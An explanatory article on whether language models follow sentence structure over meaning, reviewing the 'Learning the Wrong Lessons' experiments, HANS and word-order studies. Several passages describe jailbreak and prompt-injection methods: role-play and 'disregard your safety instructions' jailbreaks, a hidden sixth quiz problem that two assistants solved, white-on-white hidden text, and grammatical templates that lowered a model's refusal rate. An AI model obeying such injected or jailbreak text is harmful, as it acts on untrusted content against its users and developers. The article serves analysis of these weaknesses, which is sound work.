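# Syntactic heuristics in language models and their part in jailbreaks and prompt injection

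## What does it mean for a model to follow sentence structure over meaning?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Sometimes a model responds to the grammatical pattern of a prompt (the text a person gives it) even when the meaning calls for a different response. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar, Sagun and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, traced this tendency to training. The usual example is a pair of questions about Paris. A model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" It reportedly also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of adverb, verb, proper noun and verb but makes no sense.

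The pair illustrates the idea but doesn't show how often it happens. In Shaib and colleagues' controlled experiment, the models mostly failed on prompts as nonsensical as this one. It is also unclear why the answer is "France". The nonsense version still contains the word "Paris", and a model that links Paris with France strongly enough would give the same answer whatever the grammar. Shaib and colleagues call this memorization of entities and treat it as an alternative to their own explanation. They also offer a more informative prompt, which keeps the grammar of a geography question but fills it with words about food. A sensible response to "Paris" would then be something like "croissant", and "France" would suggest that the grammar had influenced the answer. Ruling out memorization also requires showing that the same model misses the link between Paris and France when the grammar comes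 from another subject.

### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

A model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, stresses that this is all that happens. Questions, orders and documents are all text for the model to continue.

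Developers build this ability in stages. In pretraining, they run the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its internal numbers so that it better predicts each next token. They don't specify which features of the text the model should use, so it can come to rely on any that improve its predictions, including style. Shaib told Adam Zewe, who covered the research for MIT News, that a model trained on news articles learns how their sentences are put together as well as what they are about.

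A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, a stage called instruction tuning. They also train it to refuse certain requests. Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* describes this refusal training, or safety alignment, as happening before a chatbot's public release. A model's refusal rate is the share of requests it refuses. Companies may add separate filters around the model, but the refusals it learns in training are responses to text, so they can depend on the wrong features of that text, just as an answer about geography can.

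### Templates, domains and meaning

A part-of-speech tag labels a word's grammatical class. Shaib and colleagues used the English tags from spaCy, a text-processing library. Below are rough tags for the two Paris questions, assigned by hand using the same labels. A program might tag the nonsense differently.

| Sensible question | Tag | Nonsense question | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | question adverb (WRB) | Quickly | adverb (RB) |
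| is | verb, third person singular present (VBZ) | sit | verb, base form (VB) |
| Paris | proper noun, singular (NNP) | Paris | proper noun, singular (NNP) |
| located | verb, past participle (VBN) | clouded | verb, past participle (VBN) |

The two sentences match in the broad word classes that Zewe gives, but their first two words have different tags in the finer set. The researchers built their experimental templates from the finer tags, so this well-known pair matches less closely than their method requires.

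A syntactic template is a sequence of part-of-speech tags that occurs often in a body of text and that many different sentences can fill. For example, one statement in the experimental materials says that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another. Rewording this as "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" keeps the template and most of the meaning. Saying that one would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between the two things keeps the meaning but changes the template. Most of the research on the subject keeps the grammar fixed while changing the meaning, or the reverse, and observes how the model responds. Earlier work by the same group found that these templates are common in training text and also appear in model output.

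Every prompt also has a domain, the subject area or task it belongs to, such as geography or labelling messages as positive or negative. A prompt's meaning determines its domain. But if nearly all the geography questions in a training set share one template, and questions about films share another, the template also predicts the domain quite well. A model can then do well in training by using the template, even though the order of adverbs and verbs has nothing to do with why "France" is the right answer.

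Statisticians call a regularity like this a spurious correlation when it predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes the answer right. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a language model trained to tell computer code from prose using only Spanish code and English prose. When the researchers tested the model on English code and Spanish prose, it sorted the passages by language. Training had never penalized this, because sorting by language and sorting code from prose gave the same answer for every training passage.

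Syntactic-domain reliance is the corresponding fault with grammar. A model shows it when it uses a prompt's syntactic template as evidence of the prompt's domain even where the meaning indicates otherwise. Structure is often good evidence. "The door is open" and "Is the door open?" contain the same words, and their order marks one as a statement and the other as a question. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that syntax and meaning can't be fully separated. They write in their abstract that syntax "can also convey implicit information", and they cite constructionist linguists, who hold that grammatical patterns come paired with functions of their own. A model that ignored sentence structure would understand less, so the fault is only that models sometimes draw a conclusion about the subject from grammar that the words contradict.

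The word "template" has another meaning in this field, and the difference is important when discussing attacks. A chat template is the markup that software places around messages before a model receives them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, explain why a model needs it. A chatbot user sees separate turns, but the model receives one continuous string of text containing the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the contents of any web page the system has fetched, and the model's own earlier replies. Role tags in the chat template mark the source of each part, whereas a syntactic template describes the structure of a sentence within a message. If the same question appears in a fetched web page instead of a user's message, its role tags change but its parts of speech stay the same.

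### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes methods ranging from telling a model to disregard its safety instructions, which worked in the early years, to elaborate role-play over several prompts. For example, a bookshop's chatbot might be trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel. It declines when a customer asks who the murderer is, but names the murderer when the customer asks for a bedtime story in which the detective explains the solution to her cat.

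Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction from someone entitled to give one. David C blames applications whose developers combine their own instructions with outside content in a single prompt, then trust the model's response as if a firm boundary separated the two. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, reports a harmless prompt injection experiment with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge, but one version of the file also contained a sixth problem, invisible on the page but available to any software that extracted the text. Howard asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, for complete worked answers. Both noticed something odd about the document but still solved the hidden problem along with the rest. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25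 Years*, notes that text hidden in white on a white background, once used to fool search engines, has now turned up in a US court filing.

In the bookshop case, the person typing is the attacker, and the attack overcomes a refusal. In Howard's experiment, the person typing could just as well have been a teacher who didn't know about the sixth problem. Either assistant would have solved that problem for anyone who asked, so there was no refusal to overcome. The failure was in separating material to work on from instructions to follow.

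Some writers use "prompt injection" to cover jailbreaks as well. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, includes as an example a chatbot that gives away dangerous instructions inside a fictional story. This broad usage is fine in a general warning, but it causes confusion about what a particular experiment has shown, because a finding about refusals can be mistaken for one about untrusted documents.

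### Three claims of different strength

People who say that models follow structure over meaning may be making any of three claims, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The mildest reading is that a model uses structure as one cue among several. Hardly anyone would dispute this. A program that learns to predict text will pick up grammatical regularities, and the example of the door shows that it should.

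A stronger claim is that structure can override meaning, so that the response follows the template when the template points to one domain and the words to another. Ordinary prompts cannot test this because the two cues agree, and a model that relied wholly on grammar would look as competent as one that understood the question. A researcher has to construct prompts on which the cues conflict, then show that the response follows the grammar rather than some other cue, such as a memorized name. Because the claim is only that structure can override meaning, it would be true even of a model that nearly always followed the meaning and followed the template only after unusual training.

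The strongest claim is that attackers gain from this. Showing that syntax can override meaning is not enough to establish it, because a wrong answer to a nonsensical question about Paris doesn't help an attacker. An attacker needs a template that works on the model in question, usually without seeing its training data, and that makes the model produce something it would otherwise have withheld. The gain must also come from the grammar. If any unfamiliar text in front of a request had the same effect, the effect would not be specific to syntactic templates. The size of the gain also depends on defences, which keep changing. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that prompt-injection attacks succeeded less often over time as training methods improved, while David C doubts that developers will ever remove the weakness altogether, because models do not inherently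 distinguish instructions from data.

Shaib and colleagues accepted from earlier work that models learn sentence structure, and tested whether structure can override meaning. They trained OLMo-2 models, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, on artificial data in which each domain had its own grammatical pattern. They then looked for similar behaviour in models already in use, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tested only one use for an attacker, jailbreaking. Using templates from harmless training tasks, they lowered the rate at which OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused harmful requests, at least in some conditions. They did not test prompt injection, in which instructions are placed inside an untrusted document.

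### How the press extended the result

Zewe kept fairly close to the experiments. He described the security risk as overriding a model's refusals, and wrote only that a model "might answer" France to the nonsense question. But he also wrote that even the most powerful models can make the mistake, although the researchers had not tested reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Jessy Li, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who was not involved in the work, told him that linguistic analysis should be more central to research on language model safety.

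Coverage in December 2025 went further. Çıtak (2025), in *Study: LLMs favor sentence structure over meaning*, opened by suggesting that the finding might explain why certain prompt injection attacks succeed. He also credited the researchers with the term "syntax hacking" for what was, on the definitions above, a jailbreak. He was otherwise careful, noting, for instance, that nobody outside OpenAI could confirm what GPT-4o was trained on, and that the test for released models might be circular because the researchers had sorted templates by whether the model already answered them correctly. Hurley, in *Who needs coding?*, listed the paper among recent "prompt attacks", next to harmful requests written in verse and a long invented story that had got models to write malware. Both writers reported the answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" as a result, without qualification.

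Connecting the paper's findings to prompt injection is understandable, since the conference abstract mentions "implications for LLM security" and a lowered refusal rate already counts as prompt injection in Schneier and Raghavan's broad usage. On the narrower definition, the connection is a conjecture. The syntactic templates the paper describes mislead a model about the subject of a prompt, whereas a prompt injection misleads it about who is entitled to give orders. To connect the two, somebody would have to show that models also associate certain grammatical patterns with certain speakers, so that a sentence built like a user's command carries a user's authority wherever it appears.

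## Why would training teach a model to use grammar as a shortcut?

In pretraining, developers score a language model only on the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Training lowers this penalty, and instruction tuning usually does the same with a developer's chosen response as the text to predict. The score never depends on why the model favoured a token. A model that answers "France" gets the same score whether it understood the question or relied on the fact that questions with that grammar usually ask for a country.

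*Learning the Wrong Lessons* represents each training example as a domain, a template and a set of entities. For "Where is Paris located?", the domain is geography, the template is the question's grammar, and the entities are Paris and France. If the model can tell from the template alone which fact to give, it needs only "Paris" from the rest of the sentence to answer.

### When a template predicts a domain

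The paper defines a template τ as spuriously predictive in a domain d when τ is significantly more frequent in that domain than in the dataset as a whole, meaning that P(τ | d) is much larger than P(τ).

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are about geography. One template appears in 400 prompts, 360 of them about geography. It therefore appears in 36% of geography prompts but only 4% of all prompts, which makes it nine times as common in geography as in the whole set. A model that guesses "geography" whenever the template appears is right 90% of the time, whereas guessing "geography" for every prompt would be right only 10% of the time.

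Suppose a model has to predict each prompt's domain. If it uses only the base rate, it gives geography a probability of 0.1, and the penalty on each geography prompt is 3.32 bits (the negative base-2 logarithm of 0.1). If it uses the template, it gives geography a probability of 0.9, and the penalty falls by 3.17 bits, to 0.15. The penalty rises by the same amount on each of the 40 prompts from other domains that share the template. Because the other 360 prompts with the template are about geography, the total penalty over all 400 falls by about 1,014 bits. A real model predicts tokens, not domain labels, but a better prediction of the domain also improves its prediction of the answer.

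All this assumes that the model has no better clue to a prompt's domain than its template. If the words already identify the domain, the template adds little, and training is unlikely to strengthen the model's use of it much. The arithmetic therefore shows only that a template can be worth learning, and a model may still not rely on it.

The definition is also loose, because it sets no threshold for "significantly" and doesn't account for the size of the domain, which affects how good the guess is. A template can therefore meet the definition and still be a poor basis for an answer. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a prompt with the template belongs to the domain is P(d) × P(τ | d) / P(τ). Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 prompts were about geography and 36 of them used the template, which still occurred 400 times overall. The frequencies would again be 0.36 and 0.04, but the guess "geography"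 would be right for only 36 of the 400 prompts that used it, or 9%.

### Why correlation alone does not make a cue spurious

The words "where" and "located" are also more frequent in geography questions than elsewhere, and it is reasonable for a model to use them. A frequency count can't distinguish these legitimate cues from the template. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses invented restaurant reviews to show what such a count misses.

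Every review in the example has a food, a linking phrase such as "was" or "was not", and a description such as "delicious". The linking phrase and the description together determine whether the review is positive. The food doesn't affect this, but these reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi. Eisenstein gives positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews a probability of (1 + α)/4 each, and negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews (1 − α)/4 each. If α is 0.8, 45% of all reviews are positive pizza reviews and 5% are negative pizza reviews. A program that guesses "positive" whenever it sees "pizza" is right nine times in ten, as often as the guess from the geography template.

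Swapping "sushi" for "pizza" in a review would nevertheless leave its sentiment unchanged, a property called counterfactual invariance. The word "delicious" also predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "disappointing" does change the sentiment. The two correlations may look identical in a table of counts, so identifying the spurious one takes some knowledge of how reviews work.

A feature can also matter a great deal without correlating with the label at all. Suppose half of the positive reviews say the food "was delicious" and half say it "was not disappointing", while half of the negative reviews say it "was disappointing" and half say it "was not delicious". Neither the linking phrase ("was" or "was not") nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, but changing either one reverses it.

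Eisenstein was responding to Matt Gardner and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that in language understanding every simple correlation between an input feature and a label is spurious. He replies that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for spuriousness in the causal sense, and that almost every feature of real text will correlate with something. The practical worry is correlations that break when circumstances change. A correlation between "pizza" and positive reviews would break among reviewers who dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine a group of reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism.

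To apply the test to grammar, we change the template and keep the meaning. "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" and "Where is Paris located?" have different templates but the same answer, so a model shouldn't rely on the template to identify the domain. Grammatical structure still has legitimate uses, such as telling a question from a statement.

### Which of two cues a model learns

When the template and the words both identify the domain, the training score doesn't determine which one the model will use. The experiment with Spanish code and English prose, in which a model learned to sort by language, was one of many on this question. The researchers took 37 features of text, each with two values, and tested 663 pairs of them. For each pair, they fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on passages in which the two features always occurred together, then tested it on passages in which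 they didn't.

They found they could give each feature a single number for its strength, like a chess player's rating. The difference between two ratings predicted which feature the fine-tuned model would follow for 92.4% of the pairs left out of the calculation. Features visible throughout a passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest. Whether the passage contained lies or harmful advice was among the weakest. Exaggerating the weaker feature, for example by making every sentence false, often changed which feature the model followed if the two ratings were close, but not if they were far apart. The features ranked similarly in other models, including OLMo-2-7B.

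So a model can settle on a superficial feature even when the intended one fits the training data equally well. If developers trained a model to refuse harmful requests that all had a similar style, these results suggest that it might learn to refuse based on the style. They are weaker evidence about templates. The 37 features included whether a text was a question or a statement, a command or a description, and active or passive, but no sequences of part-of-speech tags, so nobody knows where a template would rank. The superficial and intended features also matched perfectly in training, whereas the geography template had 40 exceptions. The work is preliminary. An AI system did much of it under human direction, and the author put the chance that the overall story is right at about 80% but thought that at least one conclusion was probably wrong.

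### How common templates are in real text

The mechanism matters outside an invented example only if ordinary training text contains many templates and models learn them. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*. They tagged every word in a collection of texts by part of speech and kept the most frequent sequences of four to eight tags. One sequence of seven tags fits both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which share only the word "a".

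Researchers asked a range of models, including GPT-4o, to summarize film reviews. On average, 95% of the summaries contained at least one frequent template of six part-of-speech tags, compared with 38% of human-written texts. Long texts have more chances to contain a template, so the researchers also counted templates per word, and most of the models still used more than the human authors did. Larger models weren't consistently less repetitive.

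Models used a frequent template in 88.3% of their medical evidence reviews, but people did so almost as often, in 83.3% of theirs, because the genre is formulaic whoever is writing. In such text, certain sentence patterns cluster with medical content, which makes it easy for a model trained on it to identify the topic from the grammar.

To find where the templates came from, the researchers used OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. Of the templates in the model's output, 75% also appeared in a 10-billion-token sample of its pretraining text, compared with 34% of other tag sequences chosen at random. (The abstract gives 76% and 35%, and describes the comparison group as human-authored text.) The templates were also much more frequent in that sample than the other sequences, with a median rank of about 338 compared with 9,651.

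The model learned these templates early in training. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, at successive points in training. At the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, perplexity was about 200 for text that matched a template and about 500 for other text. Frequent tag sequences probably also contain frequent words, so vocabulary may account for some of that gap. Still, instruction tuning and refusal training are unlikely to have introduced the templates, because those stages come later and start with a model that has already learned them.

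OLMo sometimes kept the grammar of a training passage while changing its content. Given the start of a passage about industrial rents, it reproduced the sentences with different prices. Across many passages that appeared often in its training data, it repeated 5.3% word for word. Counting every continuation with the same sequence of part-of-speech tags raised the figure to 6.4%, so copying the grammar without the exact words added only 1.1 percentage points.

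The 2024 results measure only what models write, and only in English. They show that the grammatical patterns a model could use as a shortcut are common in training data, and that models learn them. They don't show that models use the patterns as a shortcut, because a model could write formulaic film summaries and still identify the topic of every prompt from its words.

### An earlier shortcut: the HANS tests

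Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. By 2019 several models did well at it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that these models had learned rules of thumb from their training data, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs called MNLI. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, they tested the models for three such rules.

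| Heuristic | Assumption | Mistake it leads to | MNLI pairs for | MNLI pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise implies any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so the doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | A premise implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so the actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
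| Constituent | A premise implies any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so the artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

The lexical overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which in turn include the constituent counts. So when all the words of a hypothesis appear in its premise, a model that assumes the hypothesis follows is right for 2,158 of 2,419 pairs, or 89%. The 261 exceptions do less to correct this assumption than their number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model could handle those by learning another shortcut about the word "not".

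A model that used these rules would score well on an ordinary test set drawn from the same source as its training data. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which the rules fail half the time. For each rule, they wrote five sentence patterns where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each pattern, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that made sense in any combination. Otherwise, a model could have rejected "The book read the student" as implausible without looking at the grammar of the premise.

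All four models tested had done well on MNLI. On HANS they were nearly always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but when it didn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, where chance is 50%. BERT, then one of the best language models available, scored 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object. People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Online workers averaged 76% and linguists 97%, but the workers' errors were spread evenly over the two answers.

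BERT's complete failure on the swapped sentences is surprising, because other research had found that it matched verbs to their subjects well. It seems to have had information about which noun was the subject but not used it. McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to the training data, which did too little to teach the models to use grammatical information for inference. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training set greatly improved performance. Model design also mattered somewhat, since a model that received each sentence already divided into phrases did better on some cases.

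The name "syntactic heuristics" is a little misleading for these rules. The lexical overlap rule ignores word order. The subsequence rule requires the words to be adjacent but ignores how they group into phrases. Only the constituent rule depends on sentence structure, and it ignores the effect of "if" on the clause that follows. A model that infers "The lawyer called the judge" from "The judge called the lawyer" uses too little structure, which is nearly the opposite of syntactic-domain reliance. The two sentences share a template, so a model that attended only to templates couldn't tell them apart. HANS supports the general mechanism, in which a model adopts a cue because it works about nine times in ten during training, but it isn't evidence that models give templates too much weight.

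### Models that cope with scrambled sentences

Some experiments suggest that models rely little on grammar. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that learns by filling in hidden words, on books and Wikipedia articles. For one version, they shuffled each sentence so that no word stayed in its original place. They then fine-tuned the model on normal sentences for standard language tasks. Its accuracy was on average only 3.3 percentage points lower than that of a model pretrained on intact text. Even on PAWS, a paraphrase test designed to require word order, it scored 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the model pretrained on intact text. A model pretrained on words drawn at random according to their frequency scored about 18 points lower on average than the intact-text model. For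 these tasks, most of the benefit of pretraining seemed to come from learning which words occur together.

Scrambling the text after pretraining often makes little difference either. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) summarizes earlier inference studies in which BERT-type models almost always gave a scrambled example the same label as the original. But the models became highly sensitive to word order once they were trained to mark scrambled text as invalid.

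It isn't obvious what a model should do with a scrambled sentence. *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) points out that, on a standard theory of meaning, a thoroughly scrambled sentence is neither true nor false, so nothing can follow from it. A model might treat the sentence as meaningless, try to work out what it meant, or process it as though the words were in order. If the model gives the same label after scrambling, we can't tell from the label whether it reconstructed the sentence or ignored the scrambling.

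The original order of a jumbled sentence can often be reconstructed from its words. A person given "located", "Paris", "is" and "where" has little trouble doing so. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to find the most likely order for shuffled words. Random shuffling had lowered accuracy on nearly all the tasks tested, but restoring the likely order removed most or all of the loss. The method can't help when two orders are equally plausible, as when either the judge or the lawyer could be the subject. Sinha and colleagues raise this objection themselves, saying that syntax concerns a sentence's actual order, not its most likely one.

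Their own results also include a large loss in accuracy. They hid the verb in sentences where another noun stood between the subject and the verb, then compared the probabilities of its singular and plural forms. The normal model gave the correct form the higher probability 91% of the time. For the model pretrained on fully shuffled sentences, the figure was 59%, not far above chance. On another set of grammatical contrasts the figures were 88% and 71%, though on a third there was almost no difference. Fine-tuning partly explains the good scores elsewhere. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning text too, accuracy hardly changed on two of the tasks but fell noticeably on the others, so the models had been learning some word order during fine-tuning.

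Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that shuffled pretraining had removed less information about word order than it appeared to. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal representations to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 2,000 training examples, it was right 82% of the time for the normal model, 66% for the shuffled one, and 50% for a version of the model without position information. Some order survived because Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, which kept the pieces of each word in sequence, and because neighbouring words in short sentences often ended up side by side again by chance.

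The gap between the normal and shuffled models also depended on the task. Ravishankar and colleagues found an average gap of only 1.75 points on two tasks, but 8.1 points on a group that depended more on context. One task in that group asks who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", and answering requires knowing who did the explaining. Two of the tasks with the largest gaps came from datasets whose makers had removed questions that a program could answer from superficial cues. On easier tests, a model can do without word order because the words alone are enough.

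The insensitivity is still only partly explained. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested the same kinds of shuffled model on word analogies and found slight changes in either direction. It lists several possible explanations, including that the tasks don't need word order or that shuffling leaves the essential order intact, but says researchers have not yet widely confirmed them.

A model that relies on templates could still produce these results, because scrambling changes only the order of the words, whereas a test for syntactic-domain reliance replaces the words and keeps the order of word classes. A model could pass the scrambling tests using vocabulary alone and still use grammar where vocabulary had been a poor guide in training. Scrambling also leaves the number of adverbs, verbs and nouns unchanged, so a model might ignore their order and still respond to the grammatical mix.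 The RoBERTa results may also not carry over to chatbots, because RoBERTa takes in all the words of a sentence at once and depends on separate position markers for their order, whereas a chatbot's model processes text from left to right.

If models learn whichever cue lowers the penalty most easily, a template should influence them most when the wording of the training data gives few hints about the domain. The fine-tuning data in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* gave few such hints because every statement described a neutral association between two things. Accuracy fell sharply on most kinds of prompt when the template came from another domain.

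## What did the controlled training experiment show?

Those neutral statements come from an artificial dataset. Shaib and colleagues took models that had finished their normal training and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on sentences whose grammar, wording and subject the researchers had chosen.

### Building the dataset

The facts come from T-REx, which *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) describes as 11 million facts matched to 3.09 million Wikipedia abstracts. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) gives the example of Dante (subject), place of birth (relation) and Florence (object). Shaib and colleagues downloaded the T-REx portion of LAMA, a benchmark of factual knowledge. That portion has up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations.

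The researchers list 24 relations in four groups: locations (such as country and capital), people (occupation, native language), organizations (founder, headquarters) and creative works (author, genre). The final training set uses 17 of these relations and has 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects. Each relation has at most 1,000 facts, so the set contains at most 17,000 different facts, and some must appear more than once, presumably in different wordings.

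"Domain" has a narrower sense here than in the example about Paris and food. The researchers call the four groups of relations domains, but they also give each relation its own template and treat each relation as a domain. One of their sample cross-domain prompts puts a fact about a capital into the template for countries, although both relations are in the location group. A change of domain can therefore be as small as asking for a capital instead of a country.

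For each relation, the researchers chose one sequence of part-of-speech tags as a template. They wrote two sentences by hand, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet generate the rest, and then checked and corrected the output. To check that the templates were distinct, they compared the pairs of neighbouring tags in each and found little overlap. They kept the wording of every statement neutral because a phrase such as "is located in" would have revealed that the subject was geographical, and the models could then have relied on the words instead of the grammar.

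The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). At each size, they used a base version and an instruct version, which had also been through instruction tuning and related training. OLMo-2's developers released its training data and code along with the models (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025), so outsiders can check what the models had learned from before the experiment. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the artificial dataset three times over, four examples at a time, which comes to about 16,200 adjustments. In testing, they always took the model's most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the differences between prompts.

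### Five versions of one statement

Each test prompt stops just before the object, which the model has to supply. The rows below show the paper's sample sentences for the country relation, with Paris as the subject. "France" is scored as the correct completion in every row.

| Setting | Prompt | Template | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … | As in training | As in training |
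| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … | As in training | Nearly the same |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … | As in training | Meant to be opposite |
| Disfluent | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … | As in training | None |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … | New | The same |

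These prompts are in-domain because their template went with countries in training. For a cross-domain prompt, the researchers kept the pair of names but used a sentence from another relation. With the template for genre, the prompt becomes "Paris — in the most straightforward terms — evidently shares an established relationship with", and the expected answer is still "France". The researchers reasoned that if a model had learned to associate templates with relations, it should do worse on cross-domain prompts.

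### How far accuracy fell

The table gives the share of correct completions for the instruct models after fine-tuning.

| Setting | 1B in-domain | 1B cross-domain | 7B in-domain | 7B cross-domain | 13B in-domain | 13B cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
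| Disfluent | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In the exact setting, the models' accuracy fell by 41 to 54 percentage points when the prompt used a sentence written for another relation. The names and the correct answer stayed the same, so the different sentence must have caused the drop.

The "mean 0.51 ± 0.06" in the paper's abstract appears to be the average drop in accuracy in the exact setting across all six models, not the accuracy that remained. Accuracy fell by 0.51, 0.41 and 0.54 in the instruct models and by 0.56, 0.45 and 0.57 in the base models, with a mean of 0.507 and a standard deviation of 0.06. On this reading, the ±0.06 describes how much the drop varied among the six models, not how much a score would change if the researchers trained the same model again. The paper gives no error bars for the individual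 scores.

Shaib and colleagues also do not say whether they kept the tested facts out of the training set. If they didn't, the model may have already trained on the sentence used as an in-domain exact prompt, and 0.93 would partly measure how well it remembered that sentence. The drop would still be real, but it would show that a model can learn a fact in one sentence and fail to produce it in another, which is a narrower result than a failure to apply general knowledge.

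### What size and instruction tuning changed

Larger models did not rely less on the template. In both the base and instruct versions, the 7B models lost the least accuracy in the exact setting and the 13B models lost the most. Instruction tuning made hardly any difference. Averaged over the three sizes and every setting except the disfluent one, accuracy fell by 0.41 in the base models and 0.40 in the instruct models.

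Both did help with paraphrases.

| Model | Paraphrase, in-domain | Paraphrase, cross-domain | Exact, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 1B instruct | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 7B base | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 7B instruct | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 13B base | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 13B instruct | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In-domain accuracy on paraphrases rose with model size, and at each size the instruct model did better than the base model. A small model that scored 0.93 on the familiar phrasing answered barely half correctly when the same idea was expressed in a new structure, while the largest model lost only about ten points. Across domains, the gains from size and instruction tuning were smaller and less consistent, and the 13B instruct model did worse than the 7B.

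The paper's explanation doesn't fully account for the 13B results. Paraphrases don't use the template from training, whichever relation they express. If the models could identify the relation only from the template, results for in-domain and cross-domain paraphrases should be about equal, as they nearly are at 1B. But at 13B the gap is 0.34 for the instruct model and 0.26 for the base model, so these models must have linked something else in the sentence to the relation. It could be vocabulary, since the sample paraphrase keeps the phrase "fundamental association" from the exact version. It could also be a shorter stretch of grammar, because a paraphrase that keeps a phrase also keeps that phrase's tags. The larger models may have learned more of the cues in the dataset.

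### Opposites and nonsense

The researchers base their claim that grammar can override meaning mostly on the antonym prompts. Replacing a statement's main words with antonyms lowered in-domain accuracy by at most three points, whereas using another relation's version of the same antonym prompt lowered it by 37 to 49 points. As the researchers' account predicts, the models were far more sensitive to which relation the sentence form belonged to than to whether the sentence affirmed or denied a connection.

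The sample antonym is a weak test of meaning, though. The two negatives in "lack a superficial detachment" cancel, so the phrase means, if anything, to be attached, and "France" is a reasonable completion. Even a proper negation wouldn't have a single right answer, because a place with no connection to Paris could be nearly anywhere except France.

Language models also had trouble with negation long before anyone tested templates. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) inserted a negation by hand into each LAMA statement. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists negation and paraphrase among several known sources of inconsistency in what models recall. A model that ignores the word "lack" will give the same answer to a statement and its opposite, and the grammar of the statement need not be the cause.

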